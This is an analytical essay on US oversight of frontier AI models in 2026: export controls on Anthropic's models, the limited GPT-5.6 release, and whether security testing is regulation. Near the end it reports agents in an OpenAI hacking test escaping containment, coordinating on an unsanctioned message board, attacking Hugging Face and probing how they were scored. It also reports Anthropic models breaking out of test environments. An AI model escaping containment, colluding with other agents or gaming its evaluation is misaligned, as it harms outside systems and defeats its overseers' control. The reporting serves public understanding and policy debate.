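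The argument depends on the word "release," because a deemed export happens only when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because the technology itself stays hidden. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. If chatting with the model isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals in the United States.

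The department's record supports this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter, and companies had relied on them for years.

In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't go that far. The bill is useful evidence but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency may already have. The advisory opinions are better evidence because the bureau wrote them itself.

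The government's most promising reply involves distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can reproduce much of Fable by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers, those answers do give away the technology. Anthropic has often complained about this practice. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreign national as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backward from it to something like its source code. The analogy is fair but not decisive, because working backward from a program is slow and inefficient, and a court might see distillation differently if it works well enough to worry the company that built the model. However, distillation has little to do with the report about hacking that prompted the order.

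Rozenshtein suggests another route. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself count as technology. Every answer reaches the user, so this argument would avoid the trouble over "release." But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, so it covered recipes and tax advice as well as exploits. It also didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

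Commerce had a stronger case for controlling the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "actual technology item itself." Such a control would apply to foreign employees who handle the weights but not to ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. It might also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the safeguards the government was worried about.

The order's worldwide scope is a separate weakness. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give a factual basis for the risk of foreign spies using them, but it finds no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department would have to argue that a narrower order would have been useless because Anthropic couldn't distinguish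 those countries' military intelligence users from other foreign users.

The order's effect on Canadian users led to a lawsuit. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, which left the court much less reason to decide the question. Based on the published rules, Legion's objection looks stronger than the government's case, but a company that loses its main product at 90 minutes' notice can't wait for a court ruling.

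### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect the government to approve each customer.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6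 Sol* (2026) says only that they are companies "whose participation has been shared with the government."

The limits covered all three versions of the model: Sol, Terra and Luna. The government's interest in Sol, the strongest, is easy to understand, because it did about as well as an earlier version of Mythos on one test of hacking ability while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI said, however, that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. The limits on Terra are harder to explain, because OpenAI described its general performance as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which was already public.

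The company said in the same post that it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It had agreed because it thought agreeing was the quickest way to a broad release.

CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that all three versions would launch publicly on July 9. Mitchell reported that the administration had given it the "green light." A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

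| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Compulsory export license | Request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; from June 26, listed organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| Time until public access | 19 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Lutnick lifted the license requirement | OpenAI launched after CAISI's tests |

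The official was technically right about OpenAI, which had no legal duty to wait. But the company received the request less than two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, and its public statements suggest it would have preferred to refuse. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on X.

### Was this a licensing system?

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the GPT-5.6 case settled a question left open on June 12, whether Anthropic was getting special treatment or the government had a new policy for everyone. Adam Conner makes the case for de facto licensing at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that after the order against Anthropic, every developer has to treat a government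 request as a threat.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that the executive order's voluntary pathway is close to a requirement, because he described a penalty for refusing it. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway.

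Calling it licensing explains why OpenAI accepted terms it disliked and why both companies ended up waiting for CAISI's tests. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone's permission, after government staff had helped test its safeguards for weeks. The order three days later was a recall, so licensing describes what developers could expect after June 12 better than what happened to Anthropic that day.

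Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects mainly to the secrecy. Without public rules, he writes, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that this has happened, but he is right that outsiders would have trouble finding out. In his later Lawfare article, he adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

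Rozenshtein worries less about the power than about the lack of any standard for using it. He thinks the export order had a more plausible legal basis than the supply chain designation, but he calls the letter "standardless" and doubts it is what Amodei had in mind when, that month, he proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and argues that the administration didn't seem to know what a company would have to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos. The four members of Congress also wanted to know what would get the order lifted and whether other public models had the same abilities.

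The lack of a standard would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online even though Anthropic's tests showed it could do the same things as Fable, but not why officials noticed Fable in particular. Part of the problem is also scientific, since Anthropic itself says AI companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Officials could still have told Anthropic what evidence they had and what would satisfy them.

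### Punishment or emergency?

Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the export order and writing that every passing day proved he had been right to kick the company out of his building. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Judge Lin found in August that the administration had already retaliated against Anthropic once.

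But the complaint that led to the order came from Amazon, which loses money if Anthropic does badly. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order and lifted it after 18 days, while the Pentagon kept fighting in court. The request to OpenAI also shows that officials worried about other companies' models. Hostility might still explain why Anthropic got a threat of prosecution on a Friday evening while OpenAI got a month of meetings. Timing might also explain the difference, because officials had time to ask OpenAI before GPT-5.6 became public, while anyone could already use Fable.

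If Sacks is right that the order was a justified emergency measure, that would explain why the government acted quickly, used an "is informed" letter, and relented once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Such a letter takes effect at once, whereas the executive order signed ten days earlier gave officials no way to compel a developer. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it disagrees with Sacks about the evidence and the procedure.

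The emergency explanation is weakest for Mythos 5. Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and only partners Anthropic had chosen could use it. Its withdrawal kept those partners from using it for two weeks to find and fix flaws before criminals found them. The government may have feared that the partners' foreign employees would pass on what they learned, but on June 26 Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of every organization on his list, and neither he nor Anthropic reported any change to Mythos itself.

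## Does the distinction between security requirements and regulation hold?

The distinction holds only for tests that developers can freely decline. A test they can't decline is regulation, even if its only aim is to stop cyberattacks. The security label still matters because American law often lets officials doing national security work skip the public comment and court review that come with ordinary regulation.

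### The argument, premise by premise

Officials have made the argument in pieces, in speeches, fact sheets and testimony. Put together as persuasively as possible, it goes like this:

1. Only the federal government knows what foreign spies and criminal groups are planning, and it can't share all of that, so only it can judge how much a model would help them.
2. It tests models to protect the country, and has no interest in governing the market for them.
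3. No developer has to take part.
4. Models and attacks change within weeks, so the tests must change faster than an agency can write rules.
5. Testing before release is therefore a security partnership and not regulation, and officials shouldn't have to run it as if it were.

The conclusion has two parts: that the testing isn't regulation, and that officials needn't follow regulatory procedures. Only the premise that the testing is voluntary supports the first part. If the Agriculture Department invited AI companies to a voluntary test of how well chatbots explain home canning, nobody would call that regulation, though it has nothing to do with national security. If the NSA's test became compulsory, it would be regulation, even with the same secret intelligence, purpose and changing methods. Airport security is regulation too, and the Transportation Security Administration publishes rules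 that airlines must follow while keeping some of the details secret.

In a study of how governments and industries get companies to comply, the research organization RAND treats security requirements as one of four elements of a compliance regime. The others are leadership and institutional capacity, verification, and enforcement. A rule that developers must protect their model weights could therefore appear in a statute, a government contract, or the bylaws of an industry consortium. It would be a security requirement in all three, but only the statute would bind a company that had never agreed to it.

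The remaining premises concern procedure and are partly true. The government knows more than any developer about foreign attackers, but less about the models. Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do, and Amazon's researchers found the hole in Fable's safeguards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), says that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. The same report puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, against the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it needs. The government and developers have good reason to work together because each knows things the other doesn't, but that hardly shows that the government can judge a model alone.

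### Six questions for any requirement

It is more useful to ask what a measure does to a company that objects than what officials call it. The table compares the August testing framework, the June order against Anthropic, and three other arrangements on six such questions. A facility clearance is the approval a defense contractor needs for classified work, and an aviation-style certificate is the kind the FAA issues for a new aircraft design.

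| | August framework | June export order | Facility clearance | California's SB 53 | Aviation-style certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory in law? | No | Yes | Only for classified work | Yes | Yes |
| Is refusal costly in practice? | Probably | Yes: civil and criminal penalties | Yes: no classified contracts | Yes: up to $1 million per violation | Yes: the design can't enter ordinary service |
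| Can government stop a release? | Not under the framework itself | Yes, to foreign nationals; in practice, to everyone | No, for ordinary products | No | Yes |
| Are the standards published? | No | The regulations are; the standard for Fable wasn't | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Can a company appeal? | No known route | Very little | Very little | Yes, in court | Yes, to an independent board and then a court |
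| Is the purpose limited to security? | Mostly | On paper | Yes | No | No |

Of the three measures with a security purpose, one is voluntary, one is compulsory, and one applies only to companies that want a particular kind of work. They are much more alike on appeals, since all three give companies little or no way to appeal. California's law and the aviation certificate bind companies more firmly than the August framework does, but under both, a company can read the requirements in advance and challenge a decision afterward.

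The practical consequences of refusing are the hardest question to answer about the August framework, because no leading developer appears to have refused. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release. He said the process was voluntary but added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI may have felt it had no choice, but it may also have found the tests useful, since Altman called the review productive.

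Other evidence of pressure is better. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had already told Congress that companies knew what tools his bureau could use on them. In June an adviser to major laboratories said they were "walking on eggshells," according to the business news site PYMNTS, which cited Politico. Industry representatives were wary even of pressing the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls.

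Companies also have something to gain. The order gives no criteria for choosing "trusted partners," so the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, stresses that a developer will need to participate if it wants federal business, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*. While a bank gives up very little by turning down an optional government seminar, a frontier developer that turns down a review could lose government customers and goodwill, and might face a harsher response to its next release.

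The Supreme Court dealt with similar pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had been sending book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanking them for their cooperation and reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no formal power to ban anything, but the Court still treated its notices as unconstitutional censorship. The case concerned speech, and whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled, so the ruling wouldn't automatically protect an AI developer. But it shows why a court might not accept that a request is voluntary just because officials call it a request.

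On paper, the framework's purpose is narrow, because its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. But the White House order also aims to promote American innovation and "global AI dominance," which are economic as well as military goals. Commerce's terms for releasing Fable in June already covered models that Anthropic hadn't built.

Writers on the left and the right worry that the government could use security requirements to influence what models say. In a paper for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A month before the order, Turner Loesel of the free-market James Madison Institute similarly warned that a government that begins by asking for guardrails against hacking could, under a later president, ask a developer to "explain why your model disagrees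 with federal policy" (Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). Neither has evidence that this has happened, and such evidence would be hard to find because the framework is unpublished.

### What the law counts as a rule or a license

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, defines "rule" and "license" broadly. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" designed to carry out, interpret or set law or policy. A license includes a permit, certificate, approval "or other form of permission."

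Neither definition depends on the government's purpose, and a statement of policy can be a rule even if nobody has to obey it. The August framework may well be a rule, since it describes how agencies will handle the most capable models from now on. This is uncertain because the act applies to agencies but not to the president, and courts have also excluded some White House offices that only advise him. But Trump assigned the framework's design to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which are all agencies.

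It is less clear that the framework creates a license. Lutnick used one of the act's words for a license when he announced that his department had helped to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted," and a license is a form of permission. The official was right about the law for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have released the model without breaking any rule.

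The act does give security special treatment. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version, but this duty doesn't apply where a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States." The exemption is better evidence against the distinction than for it, although defenders could cite it as proof that the law already separates security from regulation. Congress wouldn't have needed to exempt military rules from the procedure for rules unless they were rules.

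The exception also doesn't cover everything related to security. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover an Energy Department rule about civilian guards at the government's nuclear test site in Nevada, because the guards weren't performing a military function. Given that ruling, an agency might have trouble arguing that choosing which banks get early access to a commercial model is a military function. The NSA's own assessment of a model's hacking capabilities is much easier to defend as one.

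The act already addresses the complaint that rules take too long. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause," including when delay would be against the public interest, and courts then decide whether the reason was good enough. Cairncross's warning that any regulation would be out of date within 48 hours is therefore partly an argument for using this faster procedure.

Another part of the act requires agencies to publish their general policies and bars them from using an unpublished policy against anyone who hasn't had notice of it. Properly classified material is exempt. A small developer that wasn't invited to the August briefing could therefore reasonably complain if an official later used the framework against it.

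Export controls are exempt from nearly all of this. In the 2018 export statute, Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's definitions, its rulemaking and licensing procedures, and its provisions on court review. A company can still argue in court that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, as Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech did in June. But it can't win just by showing that the decision was arbitrary, which is the usual way to challenge an agency. A company can also appeal within the department, generally to the head of the export bureau. Kessler, who held that post, was defending the order to Congress in July.

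This exemption originated for a sensible reason, since officials who decide whether a foreign company may buy missile parts often rely on intelligence and have to act before the parts leave. But in June, Commerce used the same power on a product that Americans were using for office work, and the exemption applied there too. The order required Anthropic to get a license in the ordinary sense of the word, yet the act's protections for license holders didn't apply.

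Emergency powers in aviation, by contrast, are subject to quick independent review. The FAA can suspend an aircraft's certificate immediately if it finds a danger. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must decide within five days. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have had an independent decision by June 19, eleven days before Lutnick lifted the order.

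The more clearly the framework is voluntary on paper, the harder it is for a developer to challenge in court. Courts usually review an agency's decision only when it is final and has legal consequences. A decision by the NSA's director that a model is "covered" has no legal consequences because the developer is legally free to ignore it, even if doing so would be commercially reckless.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the order's disclaimer of licensing reinforces the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). But Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. The disclaimer therefore gives up a power that Trump probably didn't have. It may still help a developer politically, since an official who demands more than the order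 allows would be contradicting the president's written order.

Another federal law, the Defense Production Act, offers the government a more orderly way to make voluntary agreements. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* using section 708 of the act, which lets the president arrange such agreements with companies for national defense. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that join get a defense against antitrust claims. Another section lets the president survey companies about their capabilities and keep the answers confidential. A voluntary security program can evidently have a legal basis, conditions and an outside check without becoming a licensing regime.

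### How far the comparison with security clearances goes

Model testing is worth comparing with security clearances because clearances are the best example of a security decision that the law treats differently from ordinary regulation. However, no official or executive seems to have defended testing by saying that it is "security clearance, not regulation."

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and he lost his job. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but couldn't decide whether Egan was a security risk. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right'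 to a security clearance," and that courts are reluctant to intrude on such decisions unless Congress tells them to.

A supporter of the framework could use most of this reasoning. Deciding whether a model is safe to release also requires predicting future harm, based partly on secret information, and judges have no special skill at making such predictions.

But Egan wanted access to the government's secrets, whereas in model testing the government wants access to a company's product. Nobody has a right to read the Navy's documents, but a company ordinarily has a right to sell what it makes unless a law forbids it. The reason courts defer on clearances is therefore much weaker for models. That reason applies better when a developer's engineers want to see the classified results of an NSA test, because those results belong to the government.

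The rules for facility clearances are federal regulations, so they don't support the claim that security requirements are something other than regulation. For decades the Pentagon kept most of these rules in a manual that contractors agreed to follow, and in December 2020 it published them as a formal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules are public, though the information they protect is classified. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a contractor for a clearance. The contractor also has to get its key managers cleared, report foreign ownership, run a program to detect insider threats and inspect itself.

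A closer precedent for control over private technology is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defense agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor has had no dealings with the military. The order is a security measure that inventors must obey. Because it takes away the inventor's property, Congress gave it a time limit, which officials can renew each year, and allowed the inventor to appeal to the commerce secretary and seek compensation. In June 2026 Anthropic had no comparable right to compensation for 18 days of lost sales.

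### Free-market critics: regulation under another name

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called Trump's order "the regulation that will not say its name." It argued that officials put much effort into denying that the order was mandatory licensing, while giving security agencies deadlines, a benchmark and a say in who gets the best models.

Loesel expects any American checkpoint to grow the way China's algorithm registry did, because a government that can block a company's revenue can keep asking for more. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms with the state, and in 2023 it required public generative AI services to register and pass security assessments. The registry was supposed to be a light requirement that applied after deployment. Over time, by his account, regulators turned registration into a license by withholding approval until they were satisfied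 with a model's safety and the political content of its answers.

The best reply is that China's regulators had legal power over releases from 2023, and no independent courts could stop them from adding conditions. The NSA has no power over a release, and US courts have already ruled against the administration once in its fight with Anthropic. Lutnick also answered "No, the opposite" when asked whether the administration would take a heavier hand with AI releases (Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026)).

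But Loesel wrote in May, and in June the government added conditions to one release and limited another, so his prediction was more accurate than the disclaimer. His proposal has a similar weakness, because he wants developers to keep giving CAISI early access voluntarily, and OpenAI did roughly that with GPT-5.6 before officials asked it to hold the model back.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) focuses on delay. It says that FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers replace their models within months. The comparison is a stronger argument against full aviation-style approval than against a review that lasts at most 30 days. The paper also cites the rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review before publication. That narrow requirement has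 a real security purpose, but it has produced years of disputes about delay and free speech. Those officials had at least signed an agreement to accept review when they took the job.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the 30-day limit applies only to the review. The order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on trusted partners. A developer could wait three weeks for a decision on coverage, 30 days for the review, and another month for officials to settle on a list of trusted partners. Chilson still thought the order might improve on the informal approach it replaced, which he considered open to arbitrary decisions.

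### Safety advocates: too little obligation

People who want stricter rules have nearly the opposite complaint, that the framework does not require developers to submit a model, fix what the testers find or tell the public about it. Representative Lori Trahan also objects to the choice of agencies, arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned," as Nolan reported.

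Officials could fairly answer that, in ordinary cases, compulsion would add little if the leading companies already take part. That answer fails in the most important case, when a developer believes its model is safe and the government doesn't. According to Sacks, this happened with Fable, and officials then used export law because they had nothing better suited to the purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

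Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while laying the groundwork for a workable compulsory system, starting with a government benchmark. That seems right about the benchmark. But free-market critics oppose the order for the same reason, because a later administration could build on that groundwork.

A different defense is that the government isn't ready to impose obligations. Semafor accepts that nobody would trust secret tests for drugs or car safety, but suspects that officials have little to hide yet. It points out that flying was new and often fatal in the 1920s, and that making it safe took decades of regulation and engineering. If the science of testing models is at a similar stage, a detailed legal standard might require the wrong tests. But immature tests are a poor reason for secrecy, because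 outside researchers can't improve a method they have never seen.

The two groups of critics contradict each other less than they seem to. The framework can place very few duties on developers and still give officials a lot of influence, because it also places very few duties on officials, who don't have to publish a standard, explain a delay or treat two companies alike. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition has asked the White House to publish the framework. People who want no testing and people who want compulsory testing can both support that request.

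### Would open, civilian testing be safer?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who defended OpenAI's plan for mostly unclassified testing by CAISI, thinks that whether testing becomes licensing depends largely on who does the testing. thezvi quotes his warning in June that classifying the process could turn it into a "de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system."

By this reasoning, a classified threshold can lead a company to wait for permission without anyone passing a law or announcing a policy. Most people who work at AI laboratories don't have security clearances, so the researchers training a model can't know whether it is covered. The company has to ask an agency that doesn't normally explain its answers, and it can't compare its treatment with a competitor's. After a few rounds of this, a sensible company stops releasing anything important until officials seem content.

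With a published threshold, the company can work out the answer itself. If officials demand something the published rules don't mention, everyone can see that they are going beyond them. In a late June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball wrote that events had proved this analysis correct. He has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI favors testing by CAISI, so he now has an interest in the question, though he made the argument while he was still at the think tank.

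Samuel Hammond, then Ball's colleague, agreed about the secrecy but worried less about licensing. He suggested separating what needs to be secret from what doesn't. The NSA could write a private set of test questions and run a portal where anyone could submit a model for scoring, while CAISI did most of the work and published its reports with a classified annex. This would keep the questions from attackers while letting developers know how the system worked. Hammond also pointed out that foreign customers may distrust an American model that a spy agency has tested.

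The events of June and July only partly support Ball. GPT-5.6 reached the public after tests by CAISI, the civilian body he prefers, and its release still depended on those tests. Kessler pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had analyzed the danger from Fable. The Commerce Department, which is also civilian, issued the order that took Fable away. But neither case involved the open testing Ball recommended, and CAISI didn't publish a standard for either model.

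More generally, civilian agencies with published standards can still require licenses, as the FAA and the FDA do. Their openness ensures that people know when they need a license, what it requires and how to contest a refusal. Ball's argument is therefore a strong warning about how a voluntary test can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. The claim that civilian testing "is the way to ensure" that this never happens is weaker, because a president who wants to require approval can do so through CAISI too.

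Ball has also argued, with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A government that inspects how a company manages risk, much as it supervises a bank, has less reason to license each model release. Officials would still have to decide what to do if a particular model turned out to be dangerous.

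The European Union, by comparison, publicly sets out its powers to examine models in its AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, with outside experts if it chooses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that this published statutory basis is the important difference, since a government asking to see a model is neither new nor necessarily improper. However, laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office deep access because it is a regulator, and a relationship like CAISI's may well produce franker conversations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns anyway (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)).

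### Which versions survive

The claim that voluntary testing isn't regulation holds legally. It also described CAISI's early agreements well in practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, when CAISI had no power to block a release and nobody in government had tried to. The August framework has the same legal status, but Kessler's testimony about his bureau's tools makes it much harder to believe that a company could decline without consequences. Officials could make the claim more credible by committing not to use export controls, contracts or access to later models against a developer that declines.

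The claim that protecting government secrets differs from controlling private products also holds. A contractor that wants classified work can reasonably expect stricter terms and less help from the courts than a company selling its own software. But those terms are still regulations, and the difference has little relevance to frontier models, which belong to their developers.

A binding requirement is still regulation when its purpose is security. Otherwise, Biden's reporting rule, which also rested on a defense statute, wouldn't have been regulation, yet Trump's White House called it top-down regulation. The White House can't consistently deny that the June export order was regulation too, since Anthropic had less choice about obeying that order, and much less time to comply, than it had under Biden's rule.

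The more modest claim that security work needs different procedures is partly right. Publishing the questions in a hacking test would help attackers, and an official who learns of a serious flaw shouldn't have to wait for public comments before acting. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models are covered, how the government chooses trusted partners, or where a company can appeal. The Pentagon publishes that kind of information about facility clearances, even though the secrets involved include nuclear submarine designs.

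## Would a mandatory security law for frontier models end the dispute?

A mandatory law would settle whether developers have to let the government test their models, but probably not what the government may do when a test goes badly. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both now want binding federal rules. The remaining dispute is over who can stop a model and on what evidence.

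### Why legislators wanted more than the June order

Some legislators wanted compulsory security reviews long before President Trump signed his voluntary order. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarizes a failed bill that would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

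On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth." He said that developers must share dangerous models with the government and with critical infrastructure operators before release (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

The Hugging Face breach gave these legislators a much better argument. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on two of them, one an unreleased prototype, escaped the test environment and broke into outside systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found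 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. CAISI also tests models with weakened safeguards to see what they can do, so the more serious failure was that the test environment didn't contain the agents. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

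California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to build better test environments. But a lawsuit like this comes only after a break-in, and this one came four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

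Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded within days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*). It would also require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered California officials to explore a kill switch.

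Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and incident reporting (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed an AI safety caucus by November, and its founders cited the breach.

The breach doesn't fully explain the push for legislation. Senator Mark Warner introduced his Secure AI Development Act on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he had presumably drafted it earlier. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan for testing frontier models before public release (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating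 a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned.

The breach is also a weak argument for reviewing models before release, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing in-house. A compulsory version of the June order with the same timing wouldn't have stopped them. It would also create another place where people run powerful models with the safeguards off, so a law that requires more testing needs rules for containing the tests.

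### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access to evaluate them before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That is broader than the June order, whose threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, which makes the choice of agency less surprising.

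Mills describes a duty to give the NSA access, but not what would happen if the NSA found a model dangerous. That consequence matters more than whether the review is mandatory. If the NSA could only report its findings, a developer could still release a model the agency had found dangerous. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to find another power, as they did with Anthropic in June. If the NSA could refuse a release, the bill would create preclearance, which the June order disclaims.

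A deadline would matter nearly as much. If the law barred a developer from releasing a model until the NSA had finished evaluating it, but set no time limit, the NSA could block the model by never finishing. With a 30-day limit, the same requirement would cause a modest delay.

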